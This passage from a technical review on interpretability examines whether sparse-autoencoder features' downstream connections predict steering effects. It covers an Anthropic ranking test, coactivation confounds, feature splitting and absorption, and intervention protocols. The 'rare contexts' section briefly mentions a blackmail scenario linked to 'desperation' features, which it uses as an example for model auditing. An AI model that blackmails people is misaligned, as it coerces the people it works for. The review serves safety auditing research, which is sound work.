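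CircuitLens gives its language model only the input tokens that contributed to a feature's activation and, optionally, the output tokens the feature influenced. Its descriptions were competitive with the usual activation-based ones, even with a much smaller collection of text. However, for every method the researchers tested, steering a feature rarely changed the output much in the direction its description implied. They suspect that other features often have the same effect, so changing one makes little difference, and they suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead.

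None of these three pipelines gives the language model a ranked list of downstream features. Goel and colleagues consider this approach particularly promising, and their ranking test is an early attempt at it. A large-scale version would have to describe millions of features partly in terms of one another, so it would need some way to catch a wrong label before it affects other descriptions, as WeightLens does with its check on each token.

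## How well downstream connections predict steering effects

Only one experiment seems to have directly tested whether a list of downstream features helps predict which feature will change a model's answer. It is the ranking test in Anthropic's May 2026 note, "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior". The text of the note claims only a modest improvement, which is more cautious than the title.

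### The ten-group test

Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group had similar top activating examples and top unembeds, but only one changed the model's answer on a given prompt under negative multiplicative steering. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. They did this under four conditions, each giving Opus different information about the features.

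A language model may favour an option because of its place in a list. To cancel this out, the researchers put the correct feature in every position twice, so a group of four features gave eight rankings. A grader that always repeated the order of the list would then score no better than chance. The score for one ranking is

normalised rank = (place of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

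This is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last. Random guessing averages 0.5 for any group size. The first column of numbers below comes from the note, except in the guessing row, and the other two columns convert the first.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Average place among four | Equivalent share of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0% |
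| Top activating examples | 0.457 | 2.37 | 9% |
| Examples and top unembeds | 0.446 | 2.34 | 11% |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 | 24% |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 | 29% |

The last column is based on a hypothetical grader that knows the correct feature in some share of cases and guesses in the rest. With all three kinds of information, Opus did about as well as a grader that knew the answer 29% of the time. In a group of four, such a grader would put the correct feature first in about 47% of rankings, compared with 25% by guessing alone. The note doesn't include the share of rankings in which Opus put the correct feature first.

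Adding top unembeds to the examples improved the score by only 0.011, whereas adding downstream features improved it by 0.076. When Opus already had the unembeds, downstream features improved the score by 0.091.

### How much ten groups can establish

The test produced 60 to 100 rankings per condition, but repeated rankings of the same group are not independent evidence. If Opus misreads a feature, it will probably misread it in every ordering of the group. The note gives no confidence intervals, so the uncertainty has to be estimated roughly.

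The best score is 0.145 better than chance. For a group of four, the normalised rank under random guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.37. If Opus ranked each group the same way every time, the standard error over ten groups would be 0.37/√10, or about 0.12, and the best score would be only 1.2 standard errors from guessing. If all 80 rankings were independent, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the best score would be about 3.5 standard errors from guessing. The true standard error is presumably between these two values.

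Comparing conditions is more reliable than comparing one condition with chance, because every condition uses the same groups. But the differences are small. If each group counts equally, moving the correct feature from last place to first in a single group would improve the average by 0.1, more than the gain of 0.091. Goel and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. It appears both with and without top unembeds, but both comparisons use the same ten groups, so one unusual group could affect both.

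The researchers chose groups of features that the standard descriptions fail to separate, so the near-chance scores for examples and unembeds are partly a result of the selection and don't show that these descriptions are almost useless for features in general. Each group also had exactly one effective member. A researcher auditing a model wouldn't know whether any of the candidates affected the behaviour, and couldn't tell from a ranking if none of them did.

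The test was also limited to a single grader and to inhibition, so it doesn't directly support the desperation result, which came from positive steering. The example prompts in the note are short questions about colours, where a one-word answer either changes or doesn't. The test also had no condition in which Opus saw only the downstream features.

The result is therefore preliminary evidence that downstream features help a language model choose between features that otherwise look alike. It doesn't establish how large the benefit is or whether it extends to longer answers.

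A stronger test would need many more groups. It would take around 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.076, assuming the benefit of downstream features varied between groups with a standard deviation of 0.3. The candidates should be a random sample of the features active on each prompt, so that some groups have no effective feature and others have several. The grader should also predict how the answer will change, which Opus didn't have to do.

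Two comparisons would help explain any gain from the downstream list. The first is with a control list of features that are often active alongside the candidate but have only weak virtual weights from it. If the control list helped just as much, the gain would come from extra information about context, not the connections. The second is with the influence score from an attribution graph, which predicted the size of a deletion's effect well in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments. If that score alone picked out the correct feature, the downstream list might add little to the prediction, though it could still help explain the feature's role.

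### Related work since May 2026

No preprint since May 2026 seems to have repeated the ranking test. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported the closest related experiment in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. They steered a model to follow a document in the prompt that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

Earlier methods pick features whose activations correlate with following the document and steer many of them at once. Zhang and colleagues found that steering a single feature sometimes worked better than steering the whole set. In layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B, the most useful feature ranked relatively low by correlation. Their alternative method works as follows:

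1. Amplify each candidate feature on its own.
2. In that layer and each later one, record the five features whose activations rise most on average.
3. Count how many candidates raise each feature, and keep the features with the highest counts.
4. Find the layer in which one of these features steers best, and steer the selected features in that layer and earlier ones.

For Gemma-2-9B, this left eight features, and steering them together worked better than steering any one alone. Across three models and two datasets, the method improved accuracy by an average of 18% over the best method that steers a large set of features.

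These results suggest that links between features contain useful information about steering, but they don't test downstream profiles. Zhang and colleagues count the links arriving at a feature, not those leaving it, and they acknowledge that a feature with a low count could still work by activating good features downstream. They also measure the links by steering, whereas a virtual weight is available before any steering. Finally, they choose the layer by checking which features steer well, so the selection already uses some of the steering results the links are meant to predict.

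### Predicting whether a feature steers

Other methods try to predict steering without using a feature's connections. They predict whether a feature will steer at all, how strong the intervention must be, or how many side effects it will have. Even accurate predictions of these properties may not help someone choose between the two green features, because that requires knowing which behaviour each one affects.

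Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. They measure both roles using the feature's 20 top unembeds. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also among these 20. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If this token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of size *V*, then

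output score ≈ (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

The full definition subtracts the same quantity measured without steering, but that quantity is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so the score takes only one run of the model per feature.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were generally high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

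They then steered each feature on 50 prompt openings and counted how many of its 20 top tokens appeared in each continuation. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with output scores of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. Selecting features by score also helped within the later layers, so the benefit doesn't come only from separating early features from late ones.

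This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A feature that reliably changes the answer in some other way would fail both. AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges the steered text. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (about 1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (about 1.2-fold). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare against the lower scores in the original AxBench study. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

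The output score can indicate that a feature promotes its own top unembeds, but this helps little with the features in Goel and colleagues' test. Middle-layer features generally scored low on both measures. Even if both green features had high output scores, we couldn't tell from those scores that one of them matters for hex codes.

One of Arad and colleagues' failure cases shows that a feature with a low output score can still affect the output. The feature, in layer 8, has top unembeds such as "Primary" and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary", rather than the tokens the feature promotes directly. Later features that respond to "primary" and promote "school" would explain this. A downstream profile might have revealed them, but nobody has checked that for this feature.

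### Predicting the strength and side effects of steering

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a researcher has to steer a feature. For features related to refusal, they found the smallest multiple of each decoder vector that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Their main predictor was a feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours among the decoder vectors, which can be computed without running the model.

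Features in crowded regions tended to need less steering. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.546. It was weaker in most other settings, such as Llama-3.1-8B (about −0.2), and close to zero in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. This may be because adding one decoder vector also adds part of every similar vector, so less steering is needed if the neighbours promote refusal too. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

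Khan and colleagues predict how features rank by the steering strength they require, but explain almost none of the variation in the strength itself. They also choose the behaviour, refusal, in advance. They start with features that are more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and discard those with little effect on the output. Crowding therefore helps rank features that are already plausible candidates for refusal, but it doesn't show what an unfamiliar feature does.

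A feature's coactivation, the average correlation between its activations and those of the features most often active with it, did not reliably predict steering effects. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 59 of the 75 features were never active on the 99 prompts used to measure coactivation, so their scores were zero by construction. The apparent relationship across all 75 features was not significant among the other 16. This isn't a test of TWERA, which weights individual connections instead of scoring a whole feature.

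In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added one unit of the decoder vector at the last token for 300 features in each of four models. Duan measured stability, which is how similar the resulting logit changes are across contexts, and collateral spread, which is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

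Duan predicted stability and the number of later features disturbed from statistics available before steering. These covered the decoder vectors, activations, coactivation and the direct effect on the logits. For features outside the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of features disturbed. The best single predictor differed between models, but it was not a coactivation statistic in any of them.

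In a more practical test, Duan used the predictions to pick features that should steer cleanly and features that should not, then steered both groups on new text. The main comparison for each model gave these averages:

| Model | Stability, clean and messy groups | Collateral spread, clean and messy groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (not significant) |
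| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both properties only in GPT-2 small. In that model, features in more crowded regions also tended to disturb more later features (rank correlation 0.466). If this holds for refusal features, the ones Khan and colleagues found easiest to steer may also have more side effects. Neither study measured both refusal and side effects on the same features.

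Duan's reasoning is close to that behind virtual weights, since steering a feature should disturb the later features that are sensitive to its decoder vector. But Duan's predictors summarise each feature in a few numbers and don't identify which later features respond. They can suggest that steering a feature will disturb many others, but not whether those concern hex codes or colour names.

Similar decoder vectors can also help identify which features to steer when steering many at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, start with features whose activations distinguish wanted from unwanted outputs, then add features with similar decoder vectors. They reason that when an autoencoder splits one concept into several features, only some of them stand out statistically.

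Most of the gains were small. The largest was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. For the same task and selection method on Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 73.77% to 73.79% in the main comparison and from 68.57% to 70.22% in a later one. The two Gemma starting points differ by more than either gain, so the smaller improvements deserve some caution. The method also needs examples of the wanted behaviour, so it can't be used to discover what a single feature does.

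### Whether a feature has one effect to predict

All of these methods would be easier to use if a feature pushed the output in the same direction on every prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined how often this happens. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records how the logits of all tokens change. It then compares the directions of these changes:

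consistency = average cosine similarity between the changes in every pair of contexts

The consistency is close to 1 if removing a feature always lowers the same words by similar proportions, and close to 0 if removing it lowers "apple" in one context and "car" in another. The method also checks for more complicated patterns, such as changes that lie along a few shared directions.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to features from three autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, including value-like features selected for their role in facts about cities and countries. Of the 10,632 features with enough usable contexts, only 25 had one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions.

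The study also covered pointer-like features, which are active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only 3 of 239 had a consistent direction, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. The features still mattered as a group, since removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar random sets left it at 93.6% on average. One would expect this pattern from features that help to copy words, because the word they promote depends on the prompt.

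These figures may overstate the problem in practice. Hoang and colleagues rescale every change to the same length, so a tiny effect counts as much as one that changes the answer. They also studied only one layer of one model.

Duan added features instead of removing them, but found a similar result in Gemma-2-2B, where average stability was only about 0.2. Stability was much higher in Pythia-70M, where one layer follows the steered one, than in GPT-2 small, where four do. It was lowest in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where at least 13 follow. The models differ in many other ways, but this pattern fits the idea that a feature's effect varies more when it passes through more later features.

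A downstream profile therefore can't give a single list of words that a feature will always promote. It would be more useful for predicting which effects are possible and on which prompts they should appear. In their ten groups, Goel and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared different features. To test these predictions, researchers would keep the feature fixed and predict its effect on several prompts, as Goel and colleagues did once when they switched from a prompt about the colour of grass to one about the hex value of green.

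## When features share activation contexts

The candidates in the ten-group test of Anthropic's May 2026 note had similar top activating examples, so they were probably active in much the same text. TWERA multiplies each virtual weight by a coactivation factor, so shared contexts affect the ranking of downstream features as well as the examples. Candidates that share contexts with each other, as the two green features seem to, can have lists of downstream features that look more alike than their weights are. A connection can also look stronger than it is if the source feature shares contexts with the downstream feature.

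### Comparing candidates that are active together

Suppose that two sources, *i* and *k*, are active on the same tokens and that *i* is always *c* times as active as *k*. Then for any target *j*,

E[*aⱼaᵢ*] / E[*aⱼ*] = *c* × E[*aⱼaₖ*] / E[*aⱼ*]

The two TWERA factors are proportional, so the coactivation statistics cancel when we divide one source's score by the other's:

TWERAᵢⱼ / TWERAₖⱼ = *c* × (*Vᵢⱼ* / *Vₖⱼ*)

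Because the constant *c* is the same for every target, we can compare the two sources' effects on a particular target by comparing their virtual weights. This follows from the formula and isn't an experimental finding.

Within a single list, however, coactivation still affects the order. Suppose two green features have an activation of 5 on the same tokens and are inactive elsewhere. They have three possible targets, each with a constant strength when active. A general colour target, which raises the logits of all colour words, is active only when the sources are, so its coactivation factor is 5. A hex-digit target is active with them on a fifth of its tokens, so its factor is 1. A "say green" target is active in many other texts and coincides with them on only one in 25 of its tokens, so its factor is 0.2.

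| Target | TWERA factor | Feature A's weight | Feature A's TWERA | Feature B's weight | Feature B's TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex digits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Say "green" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| General colour | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Feature A's list begins with hex digits, which are a good guide to what sets it apart. Feature B's list begins with the general colour target, which scores five times as high as "say green". That target has exactly the same score for Feature A, so it doesn't distinguish the two features, but someone who read only the top of Feature B's list would probably conclude that it is a general colour feature. It's therefore important to compare the lists as well as read each one.

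Shared contexts can make this comparison more reliable. If two sources are active on the same tokens in the same proportions, any difference between their lists must come from the weights.

But similar top activating examples don't guarantee proportional activations. The examples usually come from the top of a feature's range, and two features with similar examples can still respond to different text at lower strengths. The lists for the real green pair could therefore differ partly because of coactivation. Correlating the two features' activations over the whole body of text would help show whether they do.

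### When both features respond to the same text

Coactivation doesn't show that the source causes the target to activate. Both may respond to the same words, and the target might be just as active without the source.

Suppose the storm feature is active at strength 2 on 20 tokens, all in shipping forecasts. A "shipping forecast" feature is active on the same 20 tokens because attention has carried forward information about the word "forecast". Its TWERA factor is 2. If the virtual weight between the two features is 0.03, the TWERA is 0.06.

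On each of these tokens, the storm feature adds only 0.06 to the forecast feature's input. If the total input is 3 and the threshold is 1, deleting the storm feature lowers the input to 2.94 and the forecast feature stays active. The connection makes almost no difference, but someone reading the list could easily build a plausible circuit around it, since storms and shipping forecasts are obviously related.

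A target that is active in many contexts has the opposite problem. Suppose that a "say thunder" feature is equally active on 1,000 tokens, 20 of which are the ones where the storm feature is active. Its factor is

(20 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.04

compared with 2 for the forecast feature. The thunder feature would need a virtual weight 50 times as large to get the same score. With a weight of 1, its TWERA is 0.04, so it ranks below the forecast feature.

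Deleting the storm feature would have a much larger effect on the thunder feature, though. On the 20 shared tokens, the storm feature adds 2 to the thunder feature's input. If other features supply another 0.5 and the threshold is 1, deleting the storm feature leaves the input at 0.5, and the thunder feature switches off on those tokens.

This bias against widely used targets is a concern because features that promote a common word are active in many kinds of text and are among the most useful for predicting an answer. A "say green" feature appeared in the list for the real Feature B despite the bias, so its virtual weight from Feature B is probably fairly large.

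ERA doesn't have this bias, because it always averages over all tokens. The forecast and thunder features therefore get the same factor, and the thunder feature's score is about 33 times as high as the forecast feature's. A large difference between the two rankings is a useful warning.

### How often coactivation indicates a causal link

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a statistical link between features is causal. The study used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) around layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each candidate link joined a feature in the residual stream before the MLP block, a feature in the block's output and a target feature in the stream after the block.

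They scored the candidates from 20 million tokens of text:

score = (*M*(both) − *M*(stream) − *M*(MLP) + *M*(all)) / standard deviation

Here *M*(both) is the target's average activation on tokens where both earlier features are active. *M*(stream) and *M*(MLP) are its averages where each is active, whether or not the other is, and *M*(all) is its average over all tokens. Subtracting these averages prevents a link from scoring highly just because its features are common. The researchers then deleted the MLP feature's contribution where both earlier features were active and measured how much the target changed.

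Of the 262,735 candidate links that passed the filters, 38,125 (14.5%) changed the target by at least two standard deviations. This threshold is fairly low for a sparse feature, whose standard deviation is small because the feature is nearly always at zero. If a feature has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, two standard deviations are about 1, or a fifth of its activation on those tokens. Most of the candidate links therefore had a fairly limited effect, or none.

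The highest-ranked candidates had strong effects more often. In Gemma-3-4B, Droste and colleagues tested only the top 30,000, and 12,139 of them (about 40%) had a strong effect. In a separate Pythia test, they deleted the residual stream feature and measured the MLP feature, and the effect was strong for 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs (91.9%). These tests covered different models and kinds of link, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a ranking based on activations can seemingly be fairly reliable at the top and poor further down.

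Adding information from the weights also helped in Pythia. Among links where the decoder vectors of the MLP feature and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the other links. But few links met this threshold, and in 88% of the strong effects, the target's decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 to those of both earlier features. These results only indirectly support using weights and coactivation together, because decoder similarity is not the same as a virtual weight.

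*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view of coactivation. In models trained on single-cell biological data, it compares links found by intervention with links found from how often features are active together. Between 91% and 95% of the target features were the same, which the paper interprets as evidence that coactivation captures genuine information flow.

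However, the two sets of links had no source features in common, so neither set can confirm individual links in the other. If a limited group of later features responds to almost everything, both methods will find that group whichever sources they start with. A stronger test would apply both methods to the same sources and check whether they find the same targets for each source.

### Rare contexts and unusual behaviour

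TWERA is an average over a body of text, but an audit often concerns a single unusual situation. For example, ordinary text probably contains very few situations like the blackmail scenario with the desperation features.

Suppose a desperation feature has an activation of 2 wherever it is active. One possible target, a feature about discussing feelings, is active only where the desperation feature is. Another, about carrying out a threat, is equally active on 5,000 tokens, mostly in crime stories, but the desperation feature is active on only five of them.

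| Target | TWERA factor | Virtual weight | TWERA | Input from the source when both are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing feelings | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carrying out a threat | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 3 |

Going by the list, this feature would seem to be about discussing desperation. But on a prompt where a desperate character is considering a threat, the source would add 15 times as much to the threat target as to the other target. An auditor who used the list to choose which features to test might leave out the one that matters.

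If the text doesn't contain the important context, the factor is zero whatever the weight. A context that occurs on one token in a billion has about an 86% chance of being absent from a random sample of 150 million tokens, assuming its occurrences are independent. Collecting more text makes the context more likely to appear but doesn't increase its share of the average.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) raises a related concern about steering with SAE features. A feature that seems to link gender and profession may function differently in contexts where their usual correlation doesn't hold, and the set of relevant features may also change. For example, if a "nurse" feature and a feature for women are active together in most of a corpus, their coactivation is weak evidence of how the model handles a prompt about a male nurse.

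Raw weights alone don't solve this. Golimblevskaia and colleagues observed that many strong weight-based connections also appear in attribution graphs for relevant inputs, but warned that such connections don't always hold across contexts.

The blackmail result shows that a TWERA-ranked list can be informative even in an unusual scenario. However, the result came from additive steering, which can activate combinations of features that don't occur in any of the text used to compute the ranking.

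### Splitting and absorption

Near-duplicate features arise partly from dictionary learning. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of a "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with 1 million features. That feature splits into two in an SAE with 4 million features and eleven in one with 34 million.

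Split features don't always share activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines them as specific features that together cover a broad feature's contexts with almost no overlap. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair in Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on those that start with a capital "L". Features like these can have very similar descriptions but different coactivation factors, so the cancellation in the shared-context derivation wouldn't apply.

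The green features are different because both were active on the same token. They fit better with what *A Geometric View* calls a feature family, a group of features that tend to be active together. The coffee study includes a similar case of five features in one SAE that broadly refer to coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words that should activate it strongly according to its description. All five features responded to words from every set, and the descriptions did not distinguish between them.

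Splitting also affects the targets. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces the "say thunder" feature, which was active on 1,000 tokens, with 50 features active on 20 tokens each. If one of them is active on exactly the same 20 tokens as the storm feature, its factor is 2 instead of 0.04. With the same virtual weight, the TWERA would rise from 0.04 to 2, although the language model hasn't changed. This makes rankings from dictionaries of different sizes hard to compare.

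Feature absorption is a more serious problem because it leaves gaps in where a feature is active. It occurs when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so representing it would take both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature. Training penalizes active features, and the penalty is smaller if only the "short" feature is active and it writes the S direction as well.

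Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated this with four made-up features at right angles to one another. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 could occur only with feature 0. The SAE's version of feature 0 now switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and its version of feature 1 wrote both directions:

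*d*(1) = direction of feature 0 + direction of feature 1

The same thing happened with "short" in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE feature in layer 3 identifies words that start with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but on "short" it is inactive and a feature for "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's. But its activation is about five times as high, so it writes a similar amount of that direction.

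To test whether this affected the model's behaviour, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short". Deleting the "short" feature had a far larger effect than deleting any other SAE feature. When they removed the S direction from the feature's decoder vector and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared.

Absorption can therefore produce two features that share downstream targets but are never active together. A later feature that reads the S direction would have a virtual weight from both. The list of downstream connections for "starts with S" would correctly suggest a role in spelling, but deleting that feature would have no effect on "short", where it is already inactive. A failed steering test might come from a gap in the feature's activations rather than a mistake in the list.

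In principle, the downstream list for "short" could also reveal its role in spelling, which its activating examples would not. But TWERA might hide this. A feature for the letter S would be active on many words, and "short" would account for only a small share of them, so the coactivation factor could be low.

These experiments used SAEs, but Ameisen and colleagues list splitting and absorption as limitations of their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) too. They suggest that smaller dictionaries may help with splitting, though they capture less of the model's computation.

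### Shared contexts also affect the weights

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features also mixes correlated concepts together. They trained an SAE with a single feature on data containing two concepts with orthogonal directions. The second concept could occur only with the first, and did so 20% of the time. The feature mostly followed the first concept but included some of the second in both its encoder and decoder vectors. Its cosine similarity with the second concept was about a quarter of that with the first. When the second concept was less likely to occur with the first than without it, the feature included a negative amount of the second.

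When two concepts are correlated in the training data, there can be a virtual weight between them even if the model doesn't connect them. For example, if a source feature's decoder vector is the first concept's direction plus 0.25 times the second's, and a target feature reads only the second concept with a strength of 2, the virtual weight is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which comes entirely from the correlation.

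A larger dictionary reduces hedging but doesn't seem to eliminate it. SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed some hedging at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so no size avoids both problems. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar mixing of correlated features when an SAE has too few features active at once, even if it has enough features in total. Transcoders are probably affected too, since they also have to approximate a vector with a limited number of active features, but these experiments didn't include them.

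The language model's own directions can also depend on which features are active together. In a toy model by Olah and colleagues, for example, each input activated two random features from one of two sets, each feature with a strength between 0 and 1. Features from different sets so never occurred together, and the weights between the sets varied more than those within each set.

The network's task was to reproduce its input, so ideally no feature would have any connection to a different one. By that standard, all of these weights are interference, including those within each set. Coactivation weighting would remove the weights between the sets but keep at least some of those within each set, even though the task doesn't call for them. TWERA can therefore remove a great deal of interference and still leave the kind that looks most plausible, between features from the same contexts. (This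 inference goes a step beyond the results of the note, which are themselves preliminary.)

Some of this overlap may be useful to the model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of which words occur in pieces of internet text. The networks arranged features by their coactivation patterns, so that features active together could reinforce one another. For instance, "storm" and "gale" occur together in shipping forecasts, so a network might represent them in similar directions, and each word would then strengthen the signal for the other. A positive weight between two such features could help the model without being a step in a circuit.

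*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests that correlations between inputs can strongly influence which features get similar directions. The researchers trained ten small networks on each of several correlation patterns and measured how far the networks agreed on which features had similar directions. The average correlation between networks was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 to 0.92 when they were globally correlated. Coactivation may therefore have helped determine the raw weights, so they are not an entirely independent check on it.

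### Correcting for shared contexts

Researchers can reduce these problems by recomputing the coactivation statistics on text from the domain they care about. Suppose a set of weather reports contains all 20 tokens on which the storm and "say thunder" features are both active, but only five others on which "say thunder" is active. Its factor rises from 0.04 to 40 / 25 = 1.6. For an audit, the text could be many variations on the scenario, including some where the model behaves normally.

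Contrasting prompts are important because a feature may matter when it is switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. They identified the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about invented ones, such as Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. Pooling both kinds of prompt doesn't correct TWERA's problem with inhibition, since the suppressing and suppressed features still aren't active together, but it gives researchers a list of inactive features to examine.

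The domain shouldn't be too narrow, though. If it consists of one prompt with small changes in wording, almost all active features will be active together, and the factors will no longer separate causes from coincidences. It may then be better to use coactivation only to choose the features and rank their connections by raw weight, as in the work on addition. For their smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues ended up with 2,931 features prominent on two-digit sums, which leaves at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with trillions in the whole CLT.

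Showing the raw weight beside each TWERA score helps catch connections that TWERA ranks too low, as well as high scores that come from tiny weights. A large weight with a low score could mean interference, but the target could also be widely used or the relevant context rare. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the channels that a model's weights permit and those a single prompt uses. A large weight to a relevant target is worth checking on the prompt even if its average score is low.

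When candidate features share activation contexts, researchers can subtract one feature's downstream connection scores from the other's. In the invented green example, Feature A's score minus Feature B's is 1.9 for hex digits, −0.28 for "say green" and 0 for the general colour target. The subtraction removes the shared target and makes the difference in the features' roles clear.

Subtracting scores works less well if one feature writes more strongly to every target, because even the shared targets then have different scores. Dividing the scores avoids this. Feature A's score is 20 times Feature B's for hex digits, one fifteenth of B's for "say green" and equal to B's for general colour. If all of A's scores were twice as large, the ratios would double but keep their order. However, ratios can exaggerate trivial differences, since weights of 0.001 and 0.00001 give a ratio of 100, so it makes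 sense to compare only targets that score reasonably high for at least one of the features.

A shared target that drops out of the subtracted list may still affect the answer. Both green features feed into the general colour target, so deleting either one could make every colour word less likely. The subtracted list helps explain why two features behave differently, but predicting what each one does requires its full list.

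## Testing the inference by intervening on the feature

A downstream profile gives a researcher a prediction, and intervening on the feature tests it. A single steering run isn't enough, because the answer can change or stay the same for reasons unrelated to the listed connections. A more careful test goes in this order:

1. Choose a prompt on which the feature and some of its listed downstream features are active. Write down which of them should change and which output words should become less likely.
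2. Inhibit the feature.
3. Check the listed downstream features.
4. Check the output.
5. Repeat on a prompt where the feature is active but the profile predicts no effect.
6. Repeat on both prompts with a look-alike feature as a control.

Suppose that the storm feature has a look-alike, which is active on the same word but feeds mainly into features for plural endings. The predictions would be:

| Inhibited feature | "The coast flooded because of the storm" | "The plural of 'storm' is" |
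|---|---|---|
| Storm feature | "surge" becomes less likely | no change |
| Look-alike | no change | "storms" becomes less likely |

The look-alike's effect on the plural prompt is as useful as its lack of effect on the flood prompt, because if it never changed anything, the intervention might have been too weak. The two interventions should also be similar in size. If the features have decoder vectors of equal length but activations of 10 and 2, the same steering factor changes the residual stream five times as much for the first feature as for the second.

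The green pair in Anthropic's May 2026 note comes close to this design, since inhibiting Feature A changed the hex answer but not the grass answer. However, the note's text doesn't report whether the listed downstream features changed, which is step 3, or give Feature B's result on the hex prompt.

Researchers can run such tests on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) that can set transcoder features to any value and record how the output changes. The library supports per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B.

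### Constrained and iterative patching

Patching means replacing part of a model's internal activity during a run. Patching a CLT feature at every layer it writes to can double-count the same effect.

For example, a feature might add 1 to some direction in layer 8 and another 1 in layer 9. Suppose that in the original model, layer 9 adds its 1 only because of what layer 8 wrote. Deleting the layer 8 contribution then removes both. A researcher who also subtracts 1 in layer 9 removes 3 in total, although the feature added only 2.

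Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, change the feature's contribution in a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs in that range at the new values. For a steering factor *M*, activation *a* and decoder vector *d*, each layer in the range gets

patched output = original output + (*M* − 1) × *a* × *d*(layer)

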